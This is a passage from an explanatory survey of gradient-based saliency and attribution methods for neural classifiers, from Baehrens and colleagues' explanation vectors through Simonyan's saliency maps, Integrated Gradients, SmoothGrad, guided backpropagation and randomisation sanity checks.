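| Aromatic nitrosamine, the remaining toxicophore | rank 81 |
| Five detoxicophores | mean rank 138 |

The lowest possible mean rank for five inputs is 140, so the detoxicophores ranked almost at the bottom. Very few compounds contained aromatic nitrosamine, which explains why the model did not learn its effect. Ten other random splits of the data confirmed the results.

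This strongly supports the claim that the gradients recover real chemistry, with two qualifications. If nine inputs have a mean rank of 19, at least 14 inputs that are not on the list must rank above the lowest of them, and a chemist without the list would have had to separate the known toxicophores from these. The list was also not fully independent of the data. It came from a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, which TU Berlin names as the source of 2,224 of the compounds, about a third of the total.

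The ranking is an average over the whole test set, the kind of summary the researchers had set out to improve on. Averaging worked because most toxicophores shift the prediction in the same direction in most compounds.

The evidence for local explanations comes from steroids, which chemists had known since 1983 to be immune to epoxides. Epoxides are toxicophores, groups that tend to make a compound toxic. The derivative for the epoxide feature was positive in almost all non-steroids that contained an epoxide, but just below zero in almost all steroids that contained one. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the derivatives for steroids and non-steroids were 23.14 apart, compared with 11.08 when the researchers compared a random group of compounds with the rest.

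Aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxicophore, also seemed to have less effect in steroids. The distances here were 12.51 and 5.07. The researchers were more tentative about this result, which they had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

A single global ranking would have missed the exception for steroids. But the researchers knew to look at steroids before they computed any explanation, since they had balanced them between the classes when dividing the data. The experiment shows that the gradients contain the exception, but not that someone reading vectors one at a time would have noticed it. Every result concerns a group, so the experiment also doesn't show how reliable the vector for any one compound is.

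### Where the gradient vanishes or misleads

The first of several weaknesses that Baehrens and colleagues discussed is that the gradient can be zero. Suppose three clusters lie side by side, the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two, and only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class is highest at the cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there is zero, even though that point may be the most typical member of the class.

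Their remedy was to use second derivatives. The explanation vector gives the small step that most raises the probability of another class. When the first derivatives are zero, the change in that probability depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the most influential direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For example, if the probability of the other class near the centre is 0.1 + 2·x1², the Hessian's only nonzero entry is the 4 for x1, so x1 is the relevant input. The eigenvector gives an axis but not a sign, because a step either way leads out of the cluster.

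The remedy fails if the probability is completely flat around the point, because the second derivatives are then zero as well. It would also fail for the class scores of a ReLU network, which are linear within each region. The researchers suggested a wider Parzen window for flat regions. They left methods based on distance to the class boundary for later work and expected them to be computationally demanding.

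Outliers cause a different problem. A single mislabelled example can put a bump in the model, which affects the nearby gradient more than the prediction. "How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" proposed averaging the gradients over a small box around the point, much as SmoothGrad later did for image networks. This partly conflicts with the aim of explaining the model. If the bump is part of the model, the raw gradient describes it correctly, while the average describes a smoother model than the one that was trained.

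Gaussian processes have a weaker form of the SVM's problem at the edge of the data. Their predicted probability returns to 0.5 far from all training examples. In a region where the model predicts the negative class, moving outwards therefore raises the probability of the positive class, and the explanation vectors point away from every positive example. Baehrens and colleagues replied that these vectors are too short to matter. That is fair for their rankings, in which short vectors hardly count, but less reassuring for someone who rescales a single vector to make it visible, because rescaling hides its short length, which is the only warning sign.

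The imitation is also limited because it uses only labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations. The researchers stated this and did not treat it as a defect. But suppose inputs x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and one classifier uses only x1 while another uses only x2. Their own gradients would point along different axes. The imitation would give both classifiers the same explanation vector, with equal weight on x1 and x2, and so would misdescribe both. Labelling extra points where x1 and x2 differ could reveal the difference, but the experiments did not do this.

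An outside test suggests that the imitation can also miss inputs that a classifier is known to use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a rival method called LIME, trained logistic regression models and decision trees on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one about books and one about DVDs. Each model used at most ten known words for any review, and the test measured what share of them each explanation method found. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each example, found more than 90% on average. The Parzen method found only a small share, probably because a classifier with so many inputs is hard to imitate.

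For logistic regression, the imitation must be at fault rather than the gradient. The model's exact gradient is proportional to its weights, so it is non-zero for exactly the words the model uses. For decision trees, the exact gradient is not a useful alternative to the imitation, because their output is flat almost everywhere and the gradient there is zero.

The Parzen method did better in a simulation of users deciding whether to trust a prediction. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored between 81.7 and 94.3 across four types of classifier and the two datasets, while LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7. But when the task was to choose the better of two classifiers from their explanations, the Parzen method was only slightly better than chance.

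### Counts and pixels

The inputs in the chemistry experiment were easier to interpret than those in image classification. Each was the number of times a particular substructure occurs in a molecule, so a positive derivative for "epoxide" is meaningful to a chemist. The derivative still takes some interpretation, because a molecule cannot gain a hundredth of an epoxide, and adding a whole one may change other counts too.

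A single pixel value has no such meaning, so for the digits Baehrens and colleagues had to arrange all 256 derivatives as an image and recognise missing strokes by eye. The explanation then depends on a person judging that the pattern looks like a stroke, and none of their experiments tested whether the SVM had learned anything corresponding to strokes.

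## The application to deep convolutional networks

The digits in the 2010 experiments had 256 pixels each, and the classifier chose between two classes. Three years later, Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class scores of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images from the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC-2013), an annual image-recognition competition. The network was convolutional, meaning that its early layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture and record how strongly each patch responds. For 17.7% of the competition's validation photographs, the network's five highest-scoring classes did not include the right one.

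The paper uses the gradient of a class score to produce a saliency map of a given photograph. It also uses the gradient to build an artificial image that gets a high score for a class, without starting from any photograph.

### From a linear score to a saliency map

The purpose of the saliency map was to rank the pixels of a photograph I₀ by their influence on the score S_c(I₀). A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, as a linear score w·I + b does, so Simonyan and colleagues used the first-order Taylor approximation near the photograph:

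S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Collecting the constants into b gives the linear form w·I + b again. They treat the size of each entry of w as the importance of its pixel, as in the linear model, although this w applies only near I₀.

They made the maps as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and pick the class with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that score to the pixels, which gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel.
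3. Keep the largest absolute value of the three.
4. Do this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, and average the ten maps.

Simonyan and colleagues stressed that a map needs only one backward pass, but they averaged the results of ten for each map they published. They took absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative derivatives could not cancel. The published maps are therefore probably smoother than the gradient at a single input.

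In their second interpretation, a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change affects the score a lot. They then wrote, "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image." The paper does not derive this claim, which does not follow from the Taylor expansion. A score may also be sensitive to pixels outside the object, as in the earlier example of the rooster behind flowers.

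The next sentence acknowledges Baehrens and colleagues for applying a similar technique "in the context of Bayesian classification". This description is narrow, because the 2010 work also covered support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers by imitating them.

### An image that maximises a class score

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the second technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to find out what a single hidden unit responds to. They started from a random image, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, took a step in that direction, rescaled the image to a fixed norm and repeated until the activation stopped rising. They had trained their networks without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes. They tried nine random starting images per unit, and most led to roughly the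 same pattern, which surprised them because the activation could have many separate peaks.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a whole class by looking for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

The second term penalises large pixel values, and this penalty replaces the fixed length. The search began from an image of zeros, which represents the average training image for this network, and they added that average back at the end. Because the network had learned from labels, they knew which class each output represented.

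Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability because a class's probability also rises when rival scores fall. If two classes both have a score of 2, for example, lowering the second score to −0.2 raises the first class's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, although its own score stays the same. An image made by maximising the probability might therefore show mainly what the other class does not look like. They gave this reason for the artificial images, and used the score for the saliency maps without giving a separate one.

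For a linear classifier, the two techniques give the same picture up to scale. The derivative of w·I − λ‖I‖² is w − 2λI, which is zero at I = w/(2λ), so the best image is a scaled copy of the weight vector w. The gradient of the class score at any photograph is w.

In a deep network, the saliency map and the artificial image differ because the gradient changes with the input image. A saliency map uses the gradient at one real photograph, while the artificial image is built from many gradients, nearly all computed at inputs unlike any photograph. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that their own artificial images can combine several aspects of a class's appearance. Such an image shows what would raise the class score, but it isn't evidence that the network relied on those features in any particular photograph.

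### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether saliency maps contain the location of the object by using them to enter the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013. For each photograph, entrants predict up to five classes and draw a box for each class. The answer is correct if at least one prediction has the right class and a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one.

The network had never seen a box during training. For each of its five best guesses, they computed a saliency map and turned it into a box:

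1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency, the brightest 5%, as examples of the object's colours.
2. They took the pixels below the 30% quantile as examples of the background's colours.
3. A standard segmentation method called GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the object or the background, using these colours and favouring boundaries where the colour changes.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of the object and drew a box around it.

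They needed the colour step because, in their words, the map "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object".

| Entry | Trained with object locations? | Top-5 localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency maps with GraphCut, 2013 | no | 46.4% |
| Winner of the 2013 task | yes | 29.9% |
| The Oxford group's own entry, 2012 | yes | 50.0% |

The 46.4% error includes photographs for which the network did not name the right class, so the boxes were better than that figure suggests. If the class error on the test photographs was close to the 17.7% on the validation set, the network named the right class for about 82% of them, and the box was good enough in about 65% of those cases. The improvement on the 2012 entry is harder to interpret, because that entry used both an older kind of classifier and a different way of finding boxes, and the total error does not separate their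 effects.

This is reasonable evidence that the brightest pixels are usually on the object and the dimmest usually off it, but a baseline would make it stronger. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the centre, so a fixed central box would also find some of these objects, and the paper does not report how many. GraphCut also contributes to the result, since it can complete an object from a few well-placed pixels.

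The test gives much weaker evidence about which features the network used. The localisation score measures how well a map agrees with where a person would point, and this matches what the network uses only if the network relies on the object itself. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map of what it uses would be bright on the water and would score badly. A map that just traced prominent outlines could score well even if it had little to do with how the network reached its decision.

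Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed that assumption more directly. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top guess became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer was the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They showed only three photographs, but in each they made a large change to the input and observed the effect.

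### The difference from the deconvolutional network

The main method in Zeiler and Fergus's paper was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which was meant to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. They set all other activations in the unit's layer to zero and sent the remaining signal back to the pixels, reversing the network's operations on the way. Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation operation by operation.

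In a convolution, each output is a weighted sum over a patch of the layer below. Both methods send the signal back through the same weights, which amounts to a convolution with the kernel flipped. In max pooling, the network keeps only the largest value in each small area. Both methods send the signal to the position that held this value and send nothing to the others. (Zeiler and Fergus called the recorded positions "switches".)

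Backpropagation and the deconvnet differ at the ReLU. Let X be the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. Backpropagation multiplies R by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if X is positive and 0 otherwise. The deconvnet applies a ReLU to R itself, regardless of X, so R passes only if R is positive.

| X on the way up | R on the way down | Backpropagation passes | Deconvnet passes |
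| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so they wanted the reconstructed values to be positive as well. That makes sense for reconstructing a layer's activity, but the result is no longer a derivative. (Guided backpropagation, a later method, passes the signal only when both X and R are positive.)

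The small network from the first section, f = 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − relu(x3), shows the effect of this. Its gradient at the three inputs in the table was (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, −1) or (0, 0, 0). The deconvnet starts with a signal of 1 at the output. The first unit receives 2, which is positive and passes to x1 and x2. The second unit receives −1, which the rule sets to zero. The result is (2, 2, 0) at all three inputs, even where the first unit is off and the score depends only on x3.

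Without pooling, the deconvnet gives the same pattern for every input, apart from the strength of the starting signal. In a real convolutional network, the pattern's shape depends on the image through the pooling switches. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the resemblance between a reconstruction and the original image to these switches.

Apart from the ReLU step, the deconvnet and backpropagation are equivalent for convolution and max pooling. Zeiler and Fergus's network also rescaled responses across feature maps. Their procedure has no step that reverses this, whereas backpropagation would differentiate it. Simonyan and colleagues called gradient-based visualisation a generalisation of the deconvnet because it works for units in any layer, including fully connected ones. That description is slightly loose, since neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's.

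### What changed from the 2010 proposal

Baehrens and colleagues kept the sign of each derivative, and in their chemistry experiment it separated substructures that promote mutations from those that counteract them. The 2013 maps discard the sign, but this loses less useful information for photographs than for molecules. In a photograph of a dog on grass, whether brightening a pixel raises the score for "dog" may depend on whether the dog is lighter or darker than the grass, which has little to do with whether it is a dog.

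The change from probabilities to scores stopped the gradient from shrinking merely because the classifier is confident. But it also meant that a pixel that raises every class's score equally appears bright on the map, even though changing it leaves all the probabilities the same. Simonyan and colleagues concluded that their maps highlight areas that are discriminative for a class, but the gradient of one score cannot establish this alone.

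The inputs also became harder to interpret, although the 2010 experiments had already included images of digits. The way researchers checked their results changed more. Chemists had a list of substructures known to matter for the mutation data, so the gradients could be checked against it, but nobody had a list of the features that a network ought to use for photographs. Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected test images, which guards against picking flattering examples. The reader still has to judge a map by whether its bright area falls on the object, and the localisation test quantifies the same judgement.

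### Plain gradient maps in 2026

Researchers and teachers still use the method in nearly its original form. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but adds that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, used input gradients to study a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model has no class score, so they differentiated a single number computed from the predicted movement. They then measured the share of total gradient magnitude on the object the robot was supposed to handle. Their method, which smooths the updates in the model's late layers, increased this share in all five groups of test tasks. They took the increase as a sign that the robot's actions depended more on the object.

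A larger share of the gradient on the object did not reliably come with a higher success rate for the robot. For the model Zhao and colleagues analysed, the success rate rose from 6.8% to 18.8% in one group and slightly in another, but fell by 0.2 to 2 points in the other three, though declines that small may be noise. They had separate evidence from covering the object, which changed the model's internal state more when they used their method.

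An application in number theory is closer to the 2010 chemistry experiment. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank is a whole number that describes how plentiful its rational solutions are. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, one for each prime, based on how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime. With the primes up to 10,000, the networks predicted the rank correctly for 98.3% to 99.8% of test curves, depending on the range of curves.

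Bieri and colleagues differentiated the class scores with respect to these inputs. They kept the signs in their maps for each rank because, although absolute values are conventional, the sign might have arithmetical meaning. Early in training, the maps for ranks 0 and 1 resembled murmurations, an oscillating pattern in the averaged inputs that can also be studied without machine learning. For the simplest curves, the later maps looked more like the weights in an older formula for estimating rank.

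They also measured how well the Taylor expansion accounts for the whole score when extrapolating from a curve's own input to an input of all zeros. Over the course of training, the median error ranged from about 30% to 100% of the actual change in the score. The approximation was good only in the first few rounds of training, when the network still behaved almost like a linear model.

This also explains the early resemblance to murmurations. When a nearly linear model starts from small weights, the first training steps move the weights towards the difference between the class averages, and for ranks 0 and 1 that difference is the murmuration pattern. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, found a similar concentration on small primes in a smaller network. They cautioned that the map shows that the network gives weight to the region where the known signal is strongest,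 not that it discovered murmurations independently.

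## The view that the raw gradient must be corrected

The score of a trained network is rarely close to a linear function of its input, so the gradient at one input can explain the score there poorly, as it did for the elliptic-curve networks of Bieri and colleagues. Many researchers start from the gradient and try to correct it. They object that it can be zero for an input that has already had its full effect, and that it can change erratically between nearly identical pictures. Some average gradients over several inputs, and others change the rules of the backward pass.

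### An input that has already had its effect

Saturation is easiest to see in an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The derivative at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

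Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a failure of the gradient as an attribution. They compare the input with a baseline, an input that represents the absence of a signal. They require a coordinate to get a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that coordinate and produce different outputs. They call this requirement "sensitivity", an unfortunate name because the derivative, which measures sensitivity in the usual sense, violates it.

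The zero gradient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes near x = 2. It is wrong only as a measure of what x contributed to the output, so the complaint applies to people who use the gradient that way.

Saturation can also come from the choice of output. Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as class probabilities, whose gradients shrink as the classifier becomes confident. Differentiating the class score instead avoids this, but it would not help with the function above, where the ReLU itself is inactive.

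### Gradient times input

The simplest correction is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

a_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i.

People who work with linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by its input's value, because the product is what that input adds to the score. In the earlier example, S = 3·x1 + x2 at (0, 5), the products are (0, 5), which correctly gives all the credit to x2. Changing an input's unit multiplies its value and the derivative by reciprocal factors, so the product also removes the dependence on units that Zurada and his co-authors had to correct by rescaling.

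*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions that gradient times input can address saturation. But the product is zero for any input with a zero derivative, so it does not address saturation in the one-ReLU example, where the product at x = 2 is 2 × 0 = 0.

The products can also fail to add up to the score. For the three-input network from the first section, f = 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − relu(x3), at (1, 0.5, −0.2), the gradient is (2, 2, 0) and the products are (2, 1, 0). The products sum to 3, but the score is 1. The difference is the constant −2, which the gradient omits. A ReLU network without bias terms has no such constant, so its products add up to the score exactly.

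### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues instead collected gradients along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives coordinate i the attribution

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the distance the coordinate travels. In the one-ReLU example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

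This agreement is an example of completeness, the general property that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). As α grows, the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output, and integrating each term separately gives one coordinate's attribution. The kinks in a ReLU network normally make no difference, because the line crosses them at isolated points.

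The three-input network shows how the methods compare at (1, 0.5, −0.2). On the path from (0, 0, 0) to this point, the first unit switches on after two thirds of the distance, so the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 equal 2 only in the last third.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Actual change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 (from zero input) |
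| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

x3 gets no credit with a baseline of zero but gets a lot with a baseline of 0.6, because the second unit is on at that baseline and lowers the score until x3 falls below zero. Both rows are correct, but they show contributions to changes in the score from different baselines. An Integrated Gradients map therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

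### Choosing the baseline and the path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for image networks, and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text networks. They wanted the baseline to have a score near zero and to contain no signal. A score near zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions would then include artefacts of the altered photograph. They acknowledged that random noise would also represent the absence of an object, but expected a black image to give cleaner pictures of edges.

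With a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets zero attribution because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey list several other baselines in use, including the average of the data, examples drawn from the training set and a blurred copy of the picture.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) describes one advantage of an explicit baseline. If someone shifts or stretches the inputs and adjusts the baseline and model to match, the attributions stay the same. Gradient times input, however, can change when the inputs are shifted. For example, subtracting the average picture from every photograph before training changes which pixels count as zero, and therefore the products.

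The straight line is another choice, because any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input gives attributions that add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives the same credit to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values.

They also noted that this uniqueness disappears if a method may average over several paths. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from the theory of cost sharing, raises the inputs one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each input half the credit. They called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". The axioms narrow the choice of method considerably, but they don't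 settle which division of credit is fair.

In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, one needs more points.

The evidence that the resulting maps are better was mostly visual. Sundararajan and colleagues showed photographs in which Integrated Gradients picked out distinctive parts of the object more clearly than gradient times input did. They distrusted the usual numerical tests, which scramble the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much the score drops, since the score may drop only because the network has never seen such a picture.

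Their most convincing case came from chemistry, because the attributions led to a fact about the network that they could confirm by looking at its architecture. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms of the same molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

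### Gradients that resemble noise

Saliency maps for photographs often look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side. Balduzzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied a possible cause in untrained networks with random weights. In a plain feedforward ReLU network, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs falls exponentially with the number of layers. In a very deep network, the gradient varies with the input almost like white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make gradients much more resistant to this.

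A rough calculation suggests why depth has this effect. The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network from a pixel to the score, and a route contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. If a ReLU that is on for one picture has an even chance of being on for another, then a route through ten ReLUs that contributes to the first picture's gradient has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to the second's. The two gradients therefore share hardly any terms.

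Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, and their mathematical result concerns untrained networks. It makes the speckle in a trained network's saliency map less surprising, but it does not prove that the speckle is meaningless. If the score really changes direction that quickly, the noisy map describes the score correctly.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces the speckle by averaging. One makes N copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise g of standard deviation σ to each, and averages the N gradients. (Another remedy is to train a smoother network in the first place, for example by adversarial training.)

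The average has an exact meaning. Define a blurred model whose score is the original score averaged over the noise:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + g)].

Moving x a little moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so one can differentiate inside the average:

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + g)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so a SmoothGrad map approximates the gradient of S_σ, which is a different model from the trained one. Averaging over a small box, as Baehrens and colleagues proposed, has the same drawback.

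Smoothing helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough. At x = 2 in the one-ReLU example, a noisy copy has a derivative of 1 if it lands below x = 1 and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1 this happens 16% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it gives about 0.02. Neither value accounts for the change of 1 in the output, and the method includes no rule for choosing σ.

The identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs. For example, S(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) equals |x|. At x = 0, half of the noisy copies have a derivative of +1 and half have −1. Their average is 0, which is the slope of the blurred model at x = 0 because its score is lowest there. Averaging the absolute values would incorrectly give a slope of 1.

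Squaring has a similar effect. If d is the derivative at a noisy copy, then

E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

The average squared derivative equals the squared gradient of the blurred model plus the variance of the derivative. A pixel can therefore look bright either because the score rises steadily with it or because its derivative fluctuates widely around zero. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues average absolute values, so they also mix slope and fluctuation. The VarGrad method keeps only the variance.

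### Changing the backward pass

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. It sharpens maps by combining the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvnet, so that only positive signals pass, and only through active units. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that negative signals come from parts of the picture that lower the activation being visualised, so removing them leaves the parts that raise it.

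Yet an input can also raise a network's output through a ReLU that receives a negative backward signal. In f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), raising x when x < 1 reduces relu(1 − x), which the network subtracts. The backward signal arriving at the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and returns 0 at every input, even though the true derivative at x = 0.5 is 1.

Guided backpropagation can also give different results for two networks that compute the same function. For example, x and relu(x) − relu(−x) are equal everywhere, so both have a derivative of 1. But guided backpropagation gives 1 for the second expression when x is positive and 0 when x is negative.

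Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be identical for two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), attributions without this property may carry information about the architecture. SmoothGrad satisfies the requirement, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the score back through the layers by special rules, do not. Someone studying a network's internal workings might accept attributions that depend on the architecture, but this dependence is harder to defend in a map meant to show which pixels mattered to the output.

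A more recent proposal changes the backward pass without discarding negative signals. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from the idea that a deep network multiplies each input by a matrix W(x) that itself depends on the input. For a given output unit, the corresponding row of W(x) plays the part of a weight vector. They call it the unit's pullback, and regard it as the unit's representation in the space of inputs. (Satkiewicz earlier used the name "excitation pullback" for the version with soft gates described below.)

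In a ReLU network with max pooling, the pullback is the ordinary gradient. In networks with smooth units the two differ, because the gradient also includes the effect of the input on W(x). The SiLU unit, for example, multiplies its input z by a gate between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the pullback uses the gate's value, 0.88, while the gradient uses the unit's derivative, 1.09.

Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the noise in ReLU gradients to the abrupt switch between on and off. A unit whose input is 0.1 passes back the whole gradient, while one whose input is −0.1 passes back none. Their method leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the switch in the backward pass with a gradual gate such as Φ(z/σ), where z is the unit's input and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the two units pass back 54% and 46% of the gradient.

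They justify the soft gate as an average. If a unit's input varies around z with standard deviation σ when the picture changes slightly, then Φ(z/σ) is the share of nearby pictures for which the unit is on. In the one-ReLU example at x = 2, the soft gate gives 0.16, the same as SmoothGrad with σ = 1, but requires no sampling. In a deep network the match is only approximate, because the argument assumes that units vary independently.

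They compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks, four explanation procedures and five measures of quality. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. The clearest improvement came from following the pullback for a few steps, recomputing it each time, and taking the total change to the picture as the explanation. This reduced infidelity, one measure of error, by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5 compared with following the gradient.

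After ten such steps towards "ostrich", photographs without any ostrich acquired recognisable necks, eyes and beaks. This is good evidence that the soft backward pass recovers something the network associates with ostriches. But the method can also add features that are absent from the photograph, which is a drawback if one wants to know what the network used there. Visual quality is also a poor guide, as guided backpropagation showed.

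### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that does not require knowing the correct map. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps for the same pictures. They randomised one more layer or block at each stage, working from the output back to the input. They also randomised single layers on their own. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

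In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel values with and without their signs. They also tested Grad-CAM, which differentiates the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heatmap.

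| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

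The plain gradient therefore passed, while guided backpropagation, which produced the sharpest pictures, failed. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between signed maps fell to about zero once the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high and the bird in the picture was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input, which was meant to make gradients more informative. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the product is zero at every background pixel whatever the gradient is, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit, which looks like an explanation.

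### Why a random network can draw the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation fails. They concluded that it and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input picture, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

For example, in a network with a single hidden layer and random weights, each hidden unit j has a filter w_j and an output weight v_j. The guided map is the sum of v_j · w_j over the units that are on and have a positive v_j. A unit is on only if its filter points at least partly in the direction of the picture. Adding many such filters with positive weights cancels their random differences and leaves the part they share, which is the picture. In the ordinary gradient, v_j is negative as often as positive, so the copies of the picture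 cancel too, leaving only noise.

The plain gradient can also trace outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter across the picture, followed by a ReLU, and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there. Near an edge the pattern changes and so does the derivative, which makes the map resemble the output of an edge detector even when the filter is random.

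### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the parameter test depends on the pictures used. In a typical photograph with one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, the trained network's maps concentrated on the relevant object while a random network's did not, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test.

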